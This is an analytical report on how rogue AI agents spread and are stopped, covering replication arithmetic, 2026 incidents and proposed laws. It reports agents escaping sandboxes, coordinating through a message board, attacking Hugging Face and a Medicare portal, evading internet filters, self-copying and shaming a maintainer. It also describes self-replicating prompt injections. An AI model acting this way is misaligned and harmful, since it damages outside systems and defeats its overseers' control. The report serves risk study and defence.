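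R is the success rate multiplied by the number of machines a copy attacks before it stops. At a 33% success rate, R would exceed 1 if each copy attacked four machines. At 6%, each copy would have to attack 17. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the targets. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find machines it can reach that have an exploitable flaw and enough computing power to run the model. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck.

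How long a copy survives matters as much. Each copying step took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that attacked one machine an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts. If just over 0.4% of them succeeded, each copy would produce more than one new copy on average, putting R above 1. This calculation assumes a steady supply of suitable targets, and an agent moving an entire language model may be noticed much sooner than an ordinary intruder.

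Guan and colleagues let an agent look for its own targets inside a closed network of 33 machines, which they had seeded with common vulnerabilities. The agent ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor. It could install the model on any machine it took over that had a suitable processor, and copies of the agent on weaker machines sent their queries to the machines running the model. In 15 seven-day experiments, the agent gained control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

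Clark breaks this performance into stages. The agent succeeded about 80% of the time at finding a vulnerability, 53% at exploiting it and 88% at copying itself with ready-made tools. Multiplied together, these rates give about a 37% chance of completing all three stages, yet the agent reached 62% of the machines. Repeated attempts probably explain the difference, because two independent attempts, each with a 37% chance, would give a 60% chance of at least one success. In a real network, too, failing a stage once may only delay an agent.

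R can't be calculated from the final count of machines either. Every copy except the original is a successor of another copy, so a chain of 21 copies has 20 successors, an average of about 0.95 per copy. Any chain that has stopped will have an average just below 1, even if R was 3 at the beginning and the agent ran out of machines. A better estimate would use the early generations, when most of the targets were still available.

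Both teams tested whether agents could copy themselves when told to, but an accident also requires an agent to try when nobody has asked it to. There is less evidence on whether agents do this. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tested tried to make copies when the system they were running came under pressure and they had access to the software that manages its machines. That could happen to a well-meaning operator who tells an agent to keep a website online no matter what. But starting an extra copy on the operator's own servers is very different from breaking into somebody else's. Air and colleagues also report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as models' success rate on self-copying tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

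### METR's rogue replication analysis

Researchers were studying this danger before any model had much of the ability it requires. In July 2023 METR, then also known as ARC Evals, proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation, in which agents acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles in the wild. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) notes that METR did not require the model to steal its own weights or escape its developer's control. One of METR's practical tasks was to set up GPT-J, an early open model, on a rented server.

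METR developed the idea in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), which treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. It analyzes a population of agents that no one operates, so the usual question of what a user asked for would no longer apply.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites METR's estimate that autonomous replication would require agents to complete tasks that take a person weeks. Models were then well short of that. GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 17 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a later METR finding that this length doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, agents would reach two working weeks (80 hours) around April 2027. An estimate of this kind is of little use for judging whether agents can complete any single stage of replication,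 and the agents in the Palisade and Toronto experiments completed short chains without meeting the threshold. Their targets were much easier than the task METR had in mind, which includes surviving while people try to shut the agents down.

Open-weight models have also become good enough to attempt the task themselves, so theft of weights matters less than it seemed to in 2024. In a few of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that the model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead of copying it from the first machine.

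Two leading companies now give self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. According to Air and colleagues, a 2024 revision made this ability a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the policy's thresholds. OpenAI moved self-replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model. Neither policy ever applied to Alibaba's Qwen models.

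### Replies from security experts

Security specialists have mostly accepted the experiments but disputed how much they show about real networks. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, calls Palisade's agent "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thinks criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks are a more realistic near-term worry than models spreading by themselves.

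One of the critics' objections is that defenders could detect the copying. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size should stand out on a monitored company network. It would also take about 13 hours on a poor connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine for organisations that work with AI, and that their agents used several methods to move the files and set up the copies, so defenders would have no single pattern to look for. Neither side has tested this on a live corporate network. Detection seems most likely to work where such transfers are unusual and somebody is watching for them.

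Hardware is a stronger objection for now. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers connected to the internet have the processors these models need. Watkins says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself because it needs so many resources. Hardware requirements limit the largest models much more than the small open-weight ones.

In the Anthropic post *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that cheap household devices could eventually be enough for a model to replicate itself. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the replication steps but made mistakes when combining them. The open-weight GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified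 test. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match that by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also expect any spread to be slow at first, with the number of copies doubling over a period of days.

Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a Meta researcher quoted in Townhall's *Anthropic Says AI Models May Soon Replicate Across Household Devices* (2026), points out that the experiments were far from a working worm. Anthropic ran one model across 15 cheap television boxes at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. The copying took place in a separate simulated network, where the researchers had left the devices open without a password, and the capable model directing it ran on other servers. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the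 post had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Both companies have commercial interests here, since Anthropic sells closed models and Meta has published open-weight ones. But the technical criticisms are correct, and nobody has yet shown the two halves of the experiment working together.

An agent may not need to carry its own model. In October 2026 the security company Symantec described a criminal agent that looks for other people's exposed AI services and uses them for its reasoning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec caught it with a decoy server that never carried out its commands. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that Symantec saw "a design meant to sustain itself" but did not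 give the number of victims. This is misuse, since people wrote the instructions, but it weakens the hardware objection because an agent that went wrong by accident could use the same services, including the thousands of Ollama servers that their owners leave open to the internet.

Harmful instructions can spread with even fewer resources than agents. A prompt injection is text, such as a line in an email, that an agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that an internal OpenAI system found injections that made simulated agents copy the same text into their own emails and files. This kind of spread doesn't require copying model weights, because each newly affected agent already has a model. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation. In this case R would depend on how many other agents read and obey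 the text, so model size and the scarcity of processors would hardly matter.

Real networks also have defences that the experiments left out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the Toronto network was deliberately vulnerable, and that dividing a network into sections, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and installing security updates would still interrupt the spread. But Guan and colleagues chose not to give their agent any way to hide, so a malicious version would probably be harder to catch.

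These defences can work without stopping every copy. If R would otherwise be 1.5, preventing slightly more than a third of successors brings it below 1, and every chain then dies out. This is harder with an agent that can look for a new flaw when an old one is closed than it was with WannaCry, which relied on a fixed set. In the Toronto experiments, the agent read published warnings about three vulnerabilities that had become public only after its model's training ended, and exploited them. Organisations that take months to install updates would therefore contribute the most to R.

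Nobody has measured R for an agent on the open internet, and the experiment would be too dangerous to run. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Geo News that the likelihood of AI models spreading by themselves is unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

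## Stopping a failing model, with and without a provider

A provider can stop an agent that reasons on its servers by cutting off access, even if the agent's harness has spread to many machines, but an agent that carries its own weights will keep running. When a failure doesn't spread, the concern is how many more will follow, which depends on who can act once someone notices the first.

A provider can detect a failure by watching its traffic or listening to its customers. It can then suspend the model, for one account or for everybody, while it looks for the cause. It can correct the model by retraining it, rewriting its system prompt or adding a filter, and customers get the corrected version with their next request. If none of that works, it can withdraw the model permanently. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports, for example, that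 an update OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI rolled the update back three days later, and ChatGPT's users didn't have to do anything.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Each operator then has to hear about the fault, recognise that it affects their copy (which may have a different name after fine-tuning), and replace or restrict that copy. Few owners of exposed Ollama servers installed even ordinary security updates.

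### A comparison in numbers

Suppose a closed model and an open-weight model both fail once in a million runs. Operators start a million runs a day on the closed model, so it fails about once a day. If they report one failure in ten, the provider hears of the problem after ten failures on average. The provider then takes a week to correct the model, during which it fails about seven more times.

The open-weight model starts with a tenth as many runs. Its use halves every 180 days, as in the earlier example, for a total of about 26 million runs.

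| Model | Failures up to the first report | Failures afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, one failure in 10 reported | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Closed, one failure in 100 reported | 100 | 7 | 107 |
| Open-weight, one failure in 10 reported, nobody reacts | 10 | 16 | 26 |

These figures assume that failures are independent, that use of the closed model stays steady until the correction, and that one report is enough to make the provider act. They also assume that the correction removes the fault completely and that no operator of the open-weight model does anything about it.

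In the second row, the open-weight model has fewer failures than the closed model only because people use it much less. If it started with a million runs a day, it would fail about 260 times. Even with a tenth of the use, it has more failures than the closed model as long as people report at least one in 18 of the closed model's failures.

Changing the last two assumptions narrows the gap. If the correction cut the failure rate by 90%, and use of the closed model then halved every 180 days, the closed model would fail about 26 more times, or 43 in all. If the operators responsible for half of the open-weight model's remaining runs repaired their copies right after the first report, its total failures would drop from 26 to about 18.

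The provider's advantage also shrinks as failures become rarer. Suppose a closed model starts with a million runs a day, its use halves every 180 days, and it fails once in 100 million runs. If nobody corrected it, it would fail 2.6 times on average. If people report one failure in ten, there is a 77% chance that the provider never hears of any, so being able to correct the model lowers the average only to 2.3. A provider that waits for a failure before acting therefore prevents few of the very rare failures at the centre of the accumulation argument.

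A provider can do much better if the same fault also causes milder failures. Suppose that for each serious failure there are 1,000 minor ones, such as an agent probing a system it has no reason to access. Ten minor failures would then occur each day, and the first report would arrive after about a day. If the correction takes another week, the expected number of serious failures drops from 2.6 to 0.08, and the chance of at least one drops from 93% to 8%. A provider can therefore prevent even the first serious failure if somebody recognises the minor ones as warnings.

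### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had such warnings for two months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline. OpenAI was the developer, provider and operator, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that no customer had used. The case is therefore evidence about a company's control over its own agents rather than the recall of a public product.

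In training, many of the agents had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages through an internal server called Artifactory. On May 8 one agent, given a task that needed files it couldn't reach, tried to use a flaw in Artifactory to get online. Other agents soon began using the server as a message board, and by May 26 some had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and the forbidden internet access.

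On June 27 a security alert led OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to exploit software flaws. They worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. Heavy agent activity brought Artifactory down on July 4, and the next day OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents found another way out the next day.

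The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. METR, which examined the agents' behaviour for OpenAI, found that roughly 700 of them took part and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Their failures count as one occasion in the earlier arithmetic because they were not independent: agents passed stolen credentials and working methods to one another.

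Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. After a separate alert on July 19, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to change the credentials, and it replied that it had already changed two of them during its own investigation. OpenAI realised only then that its agents were probably the attackers.

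OpenAI stopped the evaluation that day. By July 23 staff had reported that every version of the research model was shut down, but they later found one more and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its agents, and another nine to shut down the last version of the model. The table allows a week for a correction, which is optimistic by this standard, although OpenAI stopped the dangerous activity much earlier than July 29.

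The delay before the attack did more harm. OpenAI's responders knew about the message board two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. If the company had halted the evaluation on June 27 and kept it off until it understood what the agents were doing, the attack might well not have happened. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It has since extended the automatic monitoring of its agents' written reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Both figures come from OpenAI, and the first was easier to estimate once the company knew what to look for.

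OpenAI can also stop its agents without telling anyone. In June, agents were writing on a German wiki, and when moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses tied to OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down, and OpenAI apparently decided not to disclose the episode. If the researchers are right, OpenAI stopped the agents without giving anyone outside the company a warning that might have helped them a month later.

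### The Medicare portal

Another incident that June went unnoticed for much longer. An internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. After it failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the government gave to parliament:

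| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public files | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |

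OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records, and the government hasn't found any either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's late notice and said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI found the breach by searching the records of billions of agent evaluation and training runs. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have become known if the company had not emailed the agency. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using some 7,000 processors to search about 50 petabytes of data for such incidents. Someone running an open-weight agent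 at home may keep no records, and nobody else would have any.

The same search gives a rare hint of how often agents fail. By the time of the inquiry, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. If the search covered two billion runs and each organisation was affected by one failure, the rate would be about one in 20 million. But the true rate could be very different, because hundreds of agents may have attacked a single organisation, many of the runs may have had no internet access, and OpenAI was still searching.

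### Pauses and a shelved release

On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. It later paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). On September 20 an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

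A few days later OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions show that a company can halt even its most valuable models, at least for weeks and under heavy public pressure. But the September incident came after two months of tightened security, so the earlier fixes were incomplete. IT Brief New Zealand describes another OpenAI fix with a similar limit. The company retrained a model that had been forgetting instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new controls caught "far more" of the bad actions, though not necessarily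 all of them.

A developer of open-weight models could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just as easily, since it also decides when to publish its models. But it could not have applied any of the other pauses to copies people had already downloaded.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

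The agent's operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source software. It ran on OpenClaw, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. If his account is true, the personal attack was an agent failure, because he wanted the agent to contribute code. Nobody has independently confirmed his account, and the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) lists the agent's actions as alleged.

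The operator switched between several models from several providers, and none of these accounts identifies the one that wrote the post. That model may have been open-weight or closed, so it would be wrong to count the case as a failure of open weights.

Switching models made the agent harder to stop. It meant that no company had the full picture of what the agent was doing, according to a copy of Shambaugh's follow-up on the Longterm Wiki. Even a provider that noticed something wrong could have blocked only its own model, and the operator could have continued with another. GitHub could have closed the agent's account, which would have kept it out of matplotlib but left it running. Only the operator could have turned the whole agent off at once, and he left it running for six days after the post appeared, without explaining why.

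So a closed model doesn't guarantee that somebody will stop the agent, and the numerical comparison favors closed models too much wherever operators can switch providers this easily. Conversely, a conscientious operator can stop an open-weight agent within minutes.

### Measures when nobody can recall the model

Several other groups can do part of a provider's work for open-weight models. The open-weight model in the comparison fails about 10 times up to the first report and about 16 times after it, and these counts can be used to estimate the effects of those groups.

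Model hubs such as Hugging Face can take down a faulty model, put a warning on its page, or make a corrected version the default download. These steps reduce exposure only from future downloads. They could still help considerably, because in the Ollama study outdated software disappeared mainly as new servers replaced old ones, and a new server gets whatever the hub offers at the time. A hub could also warn people who have uploaded derivatives of the faulty model, if they named it as the parent. These measures would miss copies already downloaded, unlabeled derivatives, and copies uploaded elsewhere.

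Cloud hosts have more power. Companies that serve an open-weight model to customers can correct or withdraw their own copies, as any provider can. If hosts handled 80% of the model's runs and all of them corrected it right after the first report, the 16 later failures would fall to about 3, and the total to 13. These companies still have less control than a closed model's developer, because each host has to act separately, and a customer who dislikes the change can move to a host that hasn't made it. A cloud company that only rents out computers may not know which models run on them, but it can switch off a machine after a complaint, which shortens a failure in progress. Neither kind of host can control agents on private hardware.

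Operators can lower the failure rate itself. Law or contracts could require them to restrict an agent's permissions, keep records, monitor it and have a way to turn it off. OpenAI's investigation suggests that the software around a model can have a large effect. In preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they used the harness and system prompt that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI tested this only on its own models, and with the evaluation that had gone wrong, so the same precautions could be less effective for an open-weight model on other work. If they worked as well and the operators behind half of the runs adopted them from the start, the expected number of failures would fall from 26 to about 13, nearly all of them in the other half of the runs.

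Monitoring mainly shortens a failure, and it's harder than it sounds. After the Medicare breach, Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security told Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that if OpenAI couldn't see its own agent attacking an outside system in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either, unless they monitor their agents at runtime. Duties also depend on somebody being able to find the operator. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh was unknown for days and never gave his name.

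Better security for the systems that agents reach works even when the operator is unknown. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) four days before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. By the time of publication, Hugging Face had detected and removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and closed the flaws they had used to get in, all without knowing whether the model behind the attack was closed or open-weight. Its own AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that it says would usually take days.

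Fixing the system that an agent targets is the closest thing to a recall for open-weight models. When Services Australia took its portal offline, every copy of every model lost access to that flaw at the same time. Well-secured systems make attempted break-ins less likely to succeed, and make the successful ones shorter and less harmful. But outsiders bear the costs, and a great many systems are poorly secured. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, as saying that vulnerable systems are now so easy to discover that an AI system can do so by accident. Outside security also doesn't help an operator whose agent deletes files it was allowed to open. Backups reduce the harm in that case, but not the number of failures.

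Incident reports don't prevent failures by themselves, but the other measures depend on them. In the closed-model example, raising the share of failures that people report from one in 100 to one in 10 avoids 90 failures. Some reports are already public. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, collects complaints from several developers whose files the model had deleted without permission. OpenAI could act on such complaints for all its customers, but a report about an open-weight model has to reach the hubs, hosts, harness developers and operators separately.

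New laws may require more reports. Lieu's office describes a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report safety incidents to the US Commerce Department. Australia is considering compulsory reports of AI-related security incidents. Developers of open-weight models don't see most failures, so operators and victims would have to report them too. No such system will capture failures that nobody notices, and an operator who might be liable has a reason not to report. Reports can also be delayed after they arrive. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email to Services Australia and the prime minister's office hearing of it.

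Finally, a developer can release a safer successor and hope that people move to it. If a successor cut the half-life of the old model's use from 180 days to 60 after the first report, the old model's 16 later failures would fall to about 5. The net benefit is smaller, because the people who switch are now running the successor, which has its own failure rate. A successor also doesn't help with devices that nobody updates, or with operators who have a reason to keep the old model.

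These measures overlap, so the failures they prevent can't simply be added up. A careful operator is likely to install updates, restrict permissions and read incident reports, while a careless one may do none of these. Once all the measures have taken effect, a higher share of the remaining runs will come from private, unmonitored agents with wide permissions. Those runs may fail at a rate well above the average that testers measured.

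### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users and suspend suspicious accounts. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to restrict the model or shut it down. Defying such an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, so the government would have no switch of its own.

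Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The draft text is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

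The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. To be covered, a company must operate the system or a product that contains it, and offer the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service "or other similar mechanism". It must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

A developer that only publishes weights would probably not qualify, since a downloadable file is hardly similar to a hosted service. A cloud host that earned enough from serving an open-weight model would qualify, but its switch would work only on its own servers. The hardest case is a large company that both publishes and hosts a model, because it would have to be able to "shut down such technology" and can't do that for copies on other people's machines. A strict reading would make it unlawful for such a company to publish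 the weights at all, while a lenient one would apply the duty only to the company's own service.

The text doesn't settle this. It mentions published weights only as one factor for the department to consider when it updates the definitions each year: "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". That could lead the department to bring more open-weight developers under the law or to exempt them. Some of the incidents that would trigger the department's powers also fit closed models better, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, which hardly applies when the weights are public.

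The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and the agents were taking part in an evaluation. OpenAI had also not offered their main model to anyone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyber intrusion, and that companies might meet the legal minimum instead of competing on safety.

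The delays of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI could have stopped its agents on June 27, but its staff decided not to, and in the Medicare case it did not know for weeks that there was anything to stop. A legal duty to keep a switch would not have changed either outcome. The bill's reporting rule is more promising because it would require a company to tell the government within 15 days of learning of a serious incident. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. However, the bill would not require a switch or a report for a privately run open-weight agent.

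## Marginal risk when the harm comes from running agents

Publishing a model's weights is the last decision its developer fully controls. Researchers and officials often judge that decision by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to the baseline that would exist without it. They developed this method to assess misuse, and it needs several changes before it can assess the risk from agents whose operators intend no harm.

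### Six steps for assessing misuse

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase risk from "intentional misuse" beyond closed models or older technologies, such as web search. They were responding to studies that found a danger without checking whether it already existed. For example, open-weight models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but anyone can find the same information on the internet. Their framework has six steps:

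1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defences exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

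Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They also made two preliminary assessments. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people were already fine-tuning open-weight models to depict particular individuals, and non-experts could then use those models. Nobody can recall the models in either case, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine the marginal risk.

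Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet, and that it can't settle whether to release a model because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, calling them speculative. Because their definition covers only intentional misuse, it also leaves out much more ordinary accidents, such as an agent wiping a company's database by mistake.

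### The NTIA report

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used marginal risk to advise President Biden on open-weight models. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), draws on 332 public comments and concludes that the evidence was too weak to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommends that the government monitor the risks.

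NTIA's *Background*, the report's introductory chapter, gives three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. The risk must be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, and greater for these large, powerful models than for smaller AI models or other technologies. It must also come from future releases and add to the risk from open-weight models that people already have. NTIA adds that releasing an unsafe model isn't wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

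The condition about closed models is ambiguous when the harm comes from agents. If open-weight and closed agents fail equally often per run, an assessor might conclude that a new open-weight model has no marginal risk. But if its low price leads people to start five million runs they wouldn't otherwise have started, it will still cause additional failures.

NTIA discusses loss of control mainly in an endnote, which calls the danger "as-yet speculative". It reasoned that serious harm would probably require more capable agents than those of 2024, with wider access than people then gave them. It also noted that operators can run open-weight models with more permissions than the developer intended, and in different settings. The point about capability is now out of date, because in 2026 closed models running as agents broke into real organisations. The point about permissions still holds, and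 it applies to minor accidents as well as serious ones.

The NTIA report's detailed analysis of public safety covers two dangers, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and treats both mainly as misuse. Its *Public Safety* chapter also mentions harm that the person deploying a model doesn't want, such as a security flaw that the model introduces into an application. NTIA considers such harm easier to prevent than deliberate harm, citing a comment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to the *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* chapter, AI has more effects when it interacts with more people and systems, and testing can't anticipate every use.

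NTIA also suggests indicators for the government to track, including how well agents can manipulate their surroundings and how widely people have adopted a system. These indicators relate to failure rate and exposure, but NTIA doesn't combine them into an expected number of failures.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made a similar comparison in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded before the release that attackers could not fine-tune the model to reach a "High" level of capability, as OpenAI defines it, in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

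The evidence comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the most dangerous version of the model they could. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on hacking challenges. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

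In biology, the altered gpt-oss model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four internal tests. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than o3 at hacking, and neither model completed a task in simulated computer networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little risk. They may have overstated gpt-oss's lead, because they hadn't trained the rival open-weight models for harm in the same way.

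This is a reasonable way to study misuse, but it shows little about agent failures. The study doesn't estimate how many people would run gpt-oss, what permissions they would give it, or what they would have used instead. Exposure may be substantial. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, though downloads are a poor measure of runs.

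Some of the study's reassuring results could worry an ordinary operator. The model often did badly at hacking because it was a poor agent in general. It misjudged the time limits on its tools, underused hints, abandoned promising approaches and guessed at answers. These weaknesses make a model less useful to an attacker, but an agent that guesses with access to a company's files could do a lot of damage.

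### The same steps for agents

Kapoor and colleagues' framework can still be used for agents if each step is changed.

To define the threat, the assessor starts with a kind of failure, such as deleting live records or breaking into an outsider's system, and the conditions in which it could happen, rather than with a malicious actor. The unit of analysis is a single run of the agent. Wallace and colleagues also count attempts, but for a single attacker. They estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges, and note that this could deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. Operators start runs for their own reasons, so no such concern limits the number of chances for an accident.

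Recent work still tends to classify people by the harm they could do on purpose. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes this approach, as its title suggests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, mainly by how far each could modify a model. For agent failures, ordinary users may matter most because there are so many of them. Classifying runs by the agent's permissions and by whether anyone is watching would be more useful.

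**Existing risk.** The baseline is whatever would have happened to the same task without the release. A closed model might have done it, or an older open-weight model, or no agent at all. In this illustration, the new model fails once in two million runs:

| What would have done the task | Failures per million tasks without the release | With the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
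| An older open-weight model | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| No agent | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

If the new model takes on a million tasks from each row, the release adds 0.2 failures in total. If all three million tasks would otherwise have gone to the older open-weight model, the release prevents 1.5 failures. The zero in the bottom row may be too low, because people also delete the wrong files and an agent that takes over their work may prevent some of those accidents.

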